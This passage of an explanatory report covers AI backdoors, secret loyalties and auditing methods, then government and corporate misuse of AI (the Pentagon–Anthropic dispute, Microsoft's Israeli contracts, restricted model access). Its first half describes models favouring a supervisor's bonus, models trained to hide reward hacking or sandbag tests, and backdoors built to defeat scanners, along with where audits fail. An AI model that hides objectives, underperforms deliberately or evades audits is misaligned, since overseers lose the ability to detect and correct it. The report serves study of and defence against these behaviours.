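When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget. Models that reported to the auditor recommended an extra 4.3%, and those that reported to the board an extra 3.5%. Some increase might be reasonable for a company about to miss its target, so the difference between supervisors is more informative than the increase itself. The gap between chief executive and auditor was 3.8 percentage points, or around $3,000 on a budget of $75,000 to $80,000. As a control, the models also advised on an equipment purchase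 that had no effect on operating income, and the risk to the bonus made no detectable difference to that advice.

The main result is not very firm, because chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3.8 points about 6.5% of the time if reporting lines had no effect. The gap between the chief executive and the other two supervisors combined is firmer, at 4.2 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 2.7% of the time. A follow-up with four of the models provides better evidence. All four reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to that executive or to a colleague of the same rank. The risk to the bonus raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the chief executive stood to gain and by 4.2 points when the colleague did.

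The models also differed a lot. Five of the eight recommended significantly larger cuts when their chief executive's bonus was at risk, while OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. The average may not apply to other models, because So and Imas chose the eight after pilot tests to include some they expected to be more responsive and some less, and all eight are well behind the best models of late 2026.

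None of this was a backdoor, because nobody had trained the models to respond to a secret signal and the prompt openly stated the reporting line. The models in the experiment tended to favour whoever the prompt named as their supervisor rather than a particular person, since the fictional executive did not exist when their developers trained them. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes loyalties that somebody plants from accidental ones, as when a badly designed reward in training makes a model loyal to its company's chief executive. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are closer to the accidental kind, because they concerned one real person.

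An executive could benefit from this tendency without breaking any rule by having the company's AI agents report to the executive's office. In So and Imas's study, some changes to the prompt reduced the bias, but a general warning about conflicts of interest did not eliminate it.

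## Finding hidden behaviour in a model

An auditor who suspects a backdoor or a secret loyalty can check the training data, question the finished model, examine its internals, or review the developer's training records. If the weights are private, outsiders can only question the model unless the developer cooperates.

| Method | Access needed | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
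| Checking training data | The whole dataset and its sources | Crude poison, text of doubtful origin | Poison that looks harmless, changes made directly to the weights |
| Questioning the model | A chat window or API | Behaviour that appears often or on guessable subjects | Behaviour behind a trigger that nobody tries |
| Examining internals | The weights, and for some methods a trusted reference model | Some triggers, mostly in small models | Backdoors built to defeat the method |
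| Keeping records of training | Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite | Undeclared data, swapped weights | Harm hidden in data that the developer did declare |

### Checking the training data

A filter for poisoned text has to be extremely accurate, because an attacker may need very little of that text. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who gets 250,000 of them into the collected data can expect 250 to survive. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and find that the attacker would have to supply less than a thousandth of one percent of the text. Filters also reject clean text by mistake, and rejecting 1% of it would remove a trillion tokens from this model's training data.

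Knowing where a text came from can help when its content looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and date of each page, and which model wrote each piece of synthetic text, since a model can pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to it. They also suggest occasionally slipping known poison into the data, because if the filter misses it, somebody may have weakened the filter.

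### Questioning the model

Guessing a trigger is close to hopeless. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

50,000³ = 125 trillion

and an auditor who tried a billion a day would need about 340 years. In practice the search may be easier, because part of a trigger is often enough, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. They warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore such near misses.

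A secret loyalty may appear without a trigger if the auditor happens to ask about the right subject. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent could find such behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

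The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat window. It did best, at 58%, when a helper model wrote many openings and the suspect model continued them as plain text rather than as a conversation. Success was 53% when the agent made the suspect model write the user's next message, and 52% when it chose the first words of the suspect model's answer. A chat window offers none of these options, so an outside auditor would need the provider to allow them.

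One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. The agent rarely noticed this just by talking to the models. But when it made two of them write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with one model and 14 of 16 with the other.

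Success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. It was lowest, averaging 22%, for models that had learned from example conversations and then gone through the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. All 56 models had something to find, so these figures don't show how often the agent would report hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor might do better.

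An auditor is more likely to find hidden behaviour if the model mentions it in its written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The more often a model's reasoning mentioned its bias, the more often an auditing agent that could only question the model found the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Customers of closed models seldom see the full reasoning, so they may miss this evidence.

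Small demonstration models with secret loyalties have already passed audits limited to questioning them, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Forethought guessed that questioning would probably expose a secret loyalty in the models of January 2026, but expected this to change as models became better at keeping secrets.

### The hidden-objective experiment

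In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues planted the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by means the developers did not intend, and trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human researchers found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

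The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, it is statistically consistent with a success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%. People also can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer.

AI agents can play the game as often as the experimenters like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to stick with an early idea, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

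Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, interpretability led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a direct check confirmed it. An auditor who could only chat with the model would have neither the interpretability tools nor the training data search.

The earlier 2025 game had no innocent models designed to mislead the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included some, and the auditors did much worse. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were "sandbagging", meaning that they deliberately did badly on certain ability tests. The other three were innocent but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

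The auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internals. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which made it less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it.

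The auditors' difficulty in detecting sandbagging also applies to secret loyalty, because odd behaviour is common and most of it is harmless. Taylor and colleagues point out that their set-up resembles a malicious developer trying to fool its evaluators, because the opposing team trained the models directly to deceive. But sandbagging is a different problem from secret loyalty, and one game with five models can't establish an error rate.

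### Examining the model's internals

The simplest internal test is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity inside a model while it processes a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built, without needing examples of the trigger, for a model with a known backdoor. Given one prompt that activated the backdoor and one that didn't, the probe scored the activating prompt higher more than 99% of the time. However, a probe can detect a backdoor only when someone runs the model on a prompt that contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring everyday use than for testing a model before release.

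Scanners try to recover the trigger itself. The one that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and has the model continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included.
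2. It collects phrases that recur in this output.
3. It scores each phrase on whether the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether the output becomes less random, and whether the reply differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed reply to the trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or did not reach the final ten. The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger.

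The false-alarm figure is uncertain because the test included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The last step used different measures for fixed replies and insecure code, so scanning for another behaviour would require a measure that could detect it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that found triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted earlier version from those of the suspect, then ranks tokens by how unusually strongly the changes affect them. The baseline for this comparison is a handful of clean models trained from the same starting point. In one example, a model agreed with users' wrong answers whenever a prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152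 tokens.

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small models. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, and a corrected version flagged none. But the method failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained specifically to defeat it, and their backdoors worked as well as before. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion parameters. In earlier work that Khilar cites, the accuracy of a different way of classifying weights fell from perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters to not much better than chance on models with 7 billion, which gives some reason for caution about larger models.

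Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what each backdoor did and tried to reconstruct its trigger, which was a subject or situation rather than a fixed phrase. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai had more success in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) by looking for the general area of the trigger. They trained a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for new prompts on which the two models differed. The second model never learned the hidden behaviour, so prompts that produce large differences may be close to the trigger.

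One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts merely related to Harry Potter also produced large differences, so the auditor didn't need to guess the exact trigger. The method's ranking of prompts scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts all come first. It did less well on a model with a fixed trigger phrase, scoring 0.40 against 0.17. The output is a list of suspicious prompts, which a person still has to interpret.

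### Keeping records of how the model was trained

Records can reveal tampering that leaves no recognisable sign in the model. A common technique is the hash, a checksum that is very hard to forge. A developer can compute a hash for each batch of training data, including the previous batch's hash in the calculation. Changing an old batch then changes every later hash. If an outside body holds a copy of the latest hash, the developer can't alter the earlier records unnoticed.

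An auditor with such records could check whether anyone had added undeclared data and search the declared data for the source of a suspicious behaviour. Forethought recommends that companies track all training data in this way, audit the finished model and prevent anyone from replacing it. It suspects that frontier companies do only the audit.

Banerjee and Aarne consider keeping a complete record of training by storing a snapshot of the model after every update, along with the data used, but they expect storage to become a bottleneck. For a one-terabyte model, 100,000 updates would produce 100,000 terabytes of snapshots. Repeating the training to check the result is also difficult, because two runs on the same data don't normally produce identical weights. Even with perfect records of what the developer used, somebody would still have to recognise the poisoned data.

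### What a test result means

Suppose that 1% of models are compromised, and that a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are compromised, and the test flags 90 of these. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model is compromised is therefore

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The test clears 10 compromised models and 9,405 clean ones, so the chance that a cleared model is compromised is

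10 / (10 + 9,405) ≈ 0.1%

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many deployed models are compromised, but they show why a flag should lead to further investigation rather than an accusation. If a second test with the same accuracy also flagged the model, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the chance that the model is compromised would rise to about 77%. But the errors may not be independent, since the oddities in Taylor and colleagues' innocent models misled both the people reading transcripts and the internal probes.

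False alarms matter a great deal when compromised models are rare. If 1% of models were compromised, and Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of them but also flagged 20% of clean models, a flagged model would have only about a 4% chance of being compromised. The scanner's results on 13 clean models can't firmly rule out a false-alarm rate that high. A clear result is reassuring only if the catch rate is high. If an attacker who knew the test reduced its catch rate from 90% to 10%, a cleared model would still have an almost 1% chance of being compromised, hardly lower than before the test.

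### Why auditors need independent access

The provider of a closed model decides which of these methods an auditor can use. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the company's scanner needs the model files and can't check a model available only through an API. Khilar's method needs a trusted earlier version, but every earlier version of a closed frontier model comes from the company being audited.

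The provider could also give the auditor a clean copy of the model while customers use a compromised one. The test in the example would then flag the copy 5% of the time whether or not the deployed model was compromised, so a clear result would leave the chance of compromise unchanged at 1%. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the approved version, ideally through a channel built into the hardware. That helps an outsider only if the provider can't falsify the comparison.

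Providers may also have better AI than their auditors. Anthropic used its auditing agents on its own models before release, but an outside auditor would probably have to use a weaker public model to examine an unreleased one. If that public model came from the same provider, it might share the hidden loyalty and fail to report it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and use the different models to check one another's work. This becomes harder as fewer companies make models that are good enough.

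An internal audit is weakest when the provider is the suspect. Forethought suggests keeping the details of audits from staff, so that an insider can't train a model to pass them. This could stop an engineer, but a chief executive can probably obtain any test written by the company's own auditors. Outside auditors would need to choose their own tests, keep some secret, and have irrevocable access to the weights and training records.

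Such access also creates a risk, because each outsider who can reach the weights might steal them. Auditors could reduce this risk by working inside the provider's secure facilities, where they could run their own tests without taking a copy away. They would then have to trust that the provider had not rigged its computers to falsify the results, unless they could bring their own hardware or inspect the provider's.

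## Misuse that company leaders or governments authorise

An engineer who copies customers' conversations without permission risks dismissal and prosecution. But if the chief executive tells the engineer to search those conversations for a government agency, the engineer is doing his job, the security team has no reason to step in, and the agency's request may be legal.

Because authorised misuse can be legal, people disagree about what counts as misuse. Few people defend stealing Google's chip designs, but many would defend letting an army use AI to pick targets or letting an intelligence service search a whole population's phone calls. Most checks on these uses come from outside the security team. Executives can refuse, employees can talk to journalists, and courts and legislatures can intervene.

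Company leaders sometimes authorise questionable changes for their own reasons. For example, xAI altered Grok's answers after Musk objected to them. The largest known disputes, however, involve governments.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic made a version for national security work, Claude Gov, and gave the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) a looser usage policy than ordinary customers get. The policy permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike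 by itself. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first, and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models would strengthen his objection to surveillance, though they might resolve the one about weapons.

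On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

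Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the same time.

Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said military contractors could still use Claude for other customers. They also said one of the two designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Contractors who read Hegseth's post on 27 February had no way of knowing this.

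The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported in March that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

### Why one court ruled for Anthropic and another against it

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
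| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same, but ending in "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin had temporarily blocked the first designation in March, when she rejected as "Orwellian" the idea that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. In August she ruled that the designation was arbitrary, that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

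The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it couldn't, because the model does not change after deployment and Anthropic can no longer access it. Nor can the company read what the military types into it. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies would test first. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

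Michael's memo also raised the possibility of hidden biases and backdoors. This is a more realistic fear than a remote shutdown, because auditors who can only question a model often miss behaviour that somebody planted in it. But it applies to any closed model, including whichever one replaces Claude, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. In Lin's view, the only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted it, largely because of what the company had said to the press.

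Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Neomi Rao joined him and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Under section 4713, a supply chain risk includes the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas concluded that such training is manipulation. According to the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives made no difference.

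The opinion relies on two kinds of evidence that Claude might fail the military. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState reports that press accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

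Lin's findings make both look weaker. The government's most frequently cited example of a refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The disagreement about the operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. Before Hegseth acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

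The two courts disagree more about the government's motives than about Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, whereas Katsas and Rao found that officials acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term the government considered essential. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on the narrower statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

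Henderson thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it appears in the statute alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises her warning that the majority's reading lets the government blacklist any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. The article adds that, for example, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could also "deny" the government access, and so might count as a supply chain risk.

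On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees that Congress had other threats in mind and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary.

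The government opposed the request for a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to believe, because the ruling concerns who controls the behaviour of military AI. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

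Michael has not softened his position. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic refused only two uses, and RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

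Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Even so, the company went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small supplier that depended on military contracts might have had to give in within weeks.

### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

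The government's argument is about democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, but they did not elect Amodei. Katsas wrote that in a republic these officials must balance the risks of a new technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Commanders also need to know before an operation whether the software will work. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two prohibitions. If that is accurate, officers' dislike of the idea is understandable.

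Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, but he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

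That concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Lin likewise wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one. Refusing to sell something isn't a veto if the buyer can get it elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The remaining dispute is over whether the government may go beyond ending its own contract and stop other companies from using the supplier's product.

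The case against such penalties is that they remove one of the few checks on authorised misuse. A supplier that risks losing only one contract may refuse a use it considers dangerous, but if it risks losing every customer that works for the military, its board will probably press it to agree. Other suppliers will draw the same conclusion without being threatened. The appeals court's reasoning also applies to refusals that a developer trains into a model, which some researchers propose as a safeguard against abuse by the state.

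"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The government's own lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is lawful, and people can't easily sue over surveillance they don't know about. Amodei argued that some harmful surveillance may be legal only because nobody could do it cheaply when legislators wrote the rules.

However, a supplier's limits last only as long as its executives want them to. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon during the negotiations. It also couldn't enforce the two it kept, because they existed only in the contract and the company couldn't see how the military used Claude. A provider with worse motives could also set limits that deny a government something the public wants it to have.

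In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomes Judge Lin's ruling but objects that a few powerful people decided in closed contract talks how exposed Americans would be to surveillance. He wants Congress to write limits on surveillance into law.

A statute seems to be the best way to limit the Pentagon's use of AI for surveillance. It would apply whichever company the Pentagon bought from, and even if the Pentagon ran an open-weight model, which it can do without any supplier's consent. It would also meet the objection about accountability, because elected legislators would have set the limit. Enforcement would still be difficult, because someone outside the executive branch would have to find out what the military was doing. Until Congress acts, the companies'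 terms are one of the few restraints beyond existing law.

### Whether concentration helps or hinders a government

When a government wants something that any good model can do, such as guiding a weapon, it needs only one willing supplier. Suppose there are n capable suppliers, and each would refuse with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is

rⁿ

If any one supplier could meet a demand, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 12.5% with three suppliers and about 0.1% with ten. Refusals are therefore more likely to block such a demand in a concentrated market. Concentration also gives suppliers bargaining power, which may partly explain why the military kept using Claude in wartime after the president had banned it.

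The assumption that companies decide independently whether to refuse is optimistic, however. If the government punishes the first company that refuses, the others become less likely to refuse, and a government can put pressure on three companies more easily than on a hundred.

Demands for users' data work differently, because only one company holds a given person's chatbot conversations. Another provider's refusal does not protect that person, and the more users a provider has, the more people are exposed at once if its chief executive agrees.

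### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A provider can also stop serving a state after misuse has occurred. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system had operated since 2022, and much of the data was in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the system had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza.

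Microsoft had said in May that a review found no evidence that its technology had harmed people there. After the Guardian's report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Other contracts with the Israeli military continued, including cybersecurity work.

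It is unclear how much Microsoft knew beforehand. The Guardian traced the project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft said Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store. Staff had been protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts for months, and Microsoft fired several of them. Journalists with leaked documents, rather than the company's own oversight, brought about the change.

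Microsoft's oversight missed the recordings for a legitimate reason. Smith said the review relied on business records and internal messages because Microsoft does not look at customers' stored content. A cloud company that read its customers' files to check for misuse would violate their confidentiality, and the lawyer with the draft contract would be right to object. Usage limits are therefore hard to enforce for customers whose data the provider has promised not to read. Providers of hosted chatbots can enforce limits more easily, since they often already scan requests for abuse.

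Cutting the unit off may not have achieved much. Sources told the Guardian that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Because customers can choose from three large cloud companies, a refusal by one is mostly an inconvenience unless it embarrasses the other two into refusing as well.

The episode does show that a provider can switch off services that a foreign military relies on. Michael feared that Anthropic could do the same to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon had its own deployed copy of Claude, whereas the Israeli unit kept its data on Microsoft's computers. A state that rents AI as a hosted service has no such protection from the provider or the provider's home government. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, went offline in June 2026 after a US export-control directive. A government worried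 about this could use an open-weight model or insist on a copy that the developer can't reach.

### Models that only approved organisations may use

Providers also decide who gets their most dangerous capabilities. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2. This is a mild form of exclusive access, in which a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has. An extreme form might help a small group seize power.

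The security case for restricting access is strong. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and criminals, and repairs take time. Suppose a flaw takes 60 days to fix. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have up to 60 days to find and exploit the flaw. If defenders get it 45 days earlier, attackers have up to 15. For this reason, when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, it limited access to defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

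Restricting a model only delays attackers, who should have something comparable within about half a year because open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones. But the provider will usually have a newer model by then, so its own staff and the approved organisations can stay ahead of criminals indefinitely.

Anthropic draws up the list of organisations approved to use Mythos. A hospital or foreign bank that it turns down has to defend itself with weaker tools than its peers have. The company might also favour large customers or keep out rivals, and a rejected applicant would find this hard to prove. A list also does not guarantee that only approved people get access, since contractors reached Mythos Preview outside their assigned work.

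Exclusive capabilities also seem to have strengthened Anthropic's position with the government. Lin records that the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let any outsiders use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, while the supply chain dispute was still in court, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the model, in talks Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were deploying Mythos.

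According to Freedom Bunker, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May because it can find and patch vulnerabilities. His distinction is defensible, since repairing networks has little to do with autonomous weapons. But a company without such a model would have had much less to offer a government that had just banned it.

### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and withheld details of a discovery. They announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum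 cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The reasons for secrecy are stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it after it is fixed. A single update can't fix a weak algorithm, because every bank, browser and government office that uses it has to replace it, which can take years. Anyone who recorded encrypted messages in the meantime could read them later. Publishing the method now would help attackers far sooner than it would help most users.

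But secrecy leaves a handful of people with a great deal of power. Staff at two companies and some officials know which systems are weak, while everybody else has to guess what to replace first. An employee who knew the news in advance could have bet on the sharp fall in Bitcoin's price that followed. The US government also has conflicting interests, because the NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The agency could use the findings to read other countries' messages until those countries switch to the new standards. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and on 2 December it urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch.

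Outsiders have some limited information about the discovery. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that it is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but the agency saw no immediate threat, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The agency had learned of the findings from the US government, so it could check only what Washington chose to share. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

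Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could soon do the same. If so, withholding the methods protects people only if they replace the weak algorithms quickly, which would be easier if they knew which ones were weak. The companies could name the algorithms without publishing the attacks, although rival teams would then know where to look. They could also show the full details in confidence to independent cryptographers, who might judge whether the threat is as distant as the companies believe.

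## Using market power against customers and rivals

Programming tools such as Cursor and Windsurf run on models from other companies. Anthropic sells them access to Claude and also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code, so it supplies its own competitors. A company in this position may be able to use its control of the model to weaken or exclude those competitors, a practice economists call foreclosure.

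### How a supplier can hurt a competitor

The most direct way for a provider to use its market power is to refuse access, which the customer notices at once. It can also raise prices or forbid competing uses in its terms. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly bar rival AI laboratories from using their models.

A provider can also learn from its customers' traffic. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how firms adapt a closed model to their field by uploading specialised data to the provider, which trains the model further and runs it for them. Harvey and Thomson Reuters built legal assistants this way, using their own legal data and OpenAI's models. Even if a provider never trained its other models on such data, it could see which tasks attract the most requests and build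 a rival product for them, unless its contract forbids this.

Qian and colleagues model a provider that supplies two competing firms but doesn't compete with them. In their model, policies that make the firms compete harder on quality raise the provider's profit. A provider that also sells its own AI legal assistant has a conflicting interest, because it gains customers when rival assistants get worse.

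### Why slower service is hard to prove

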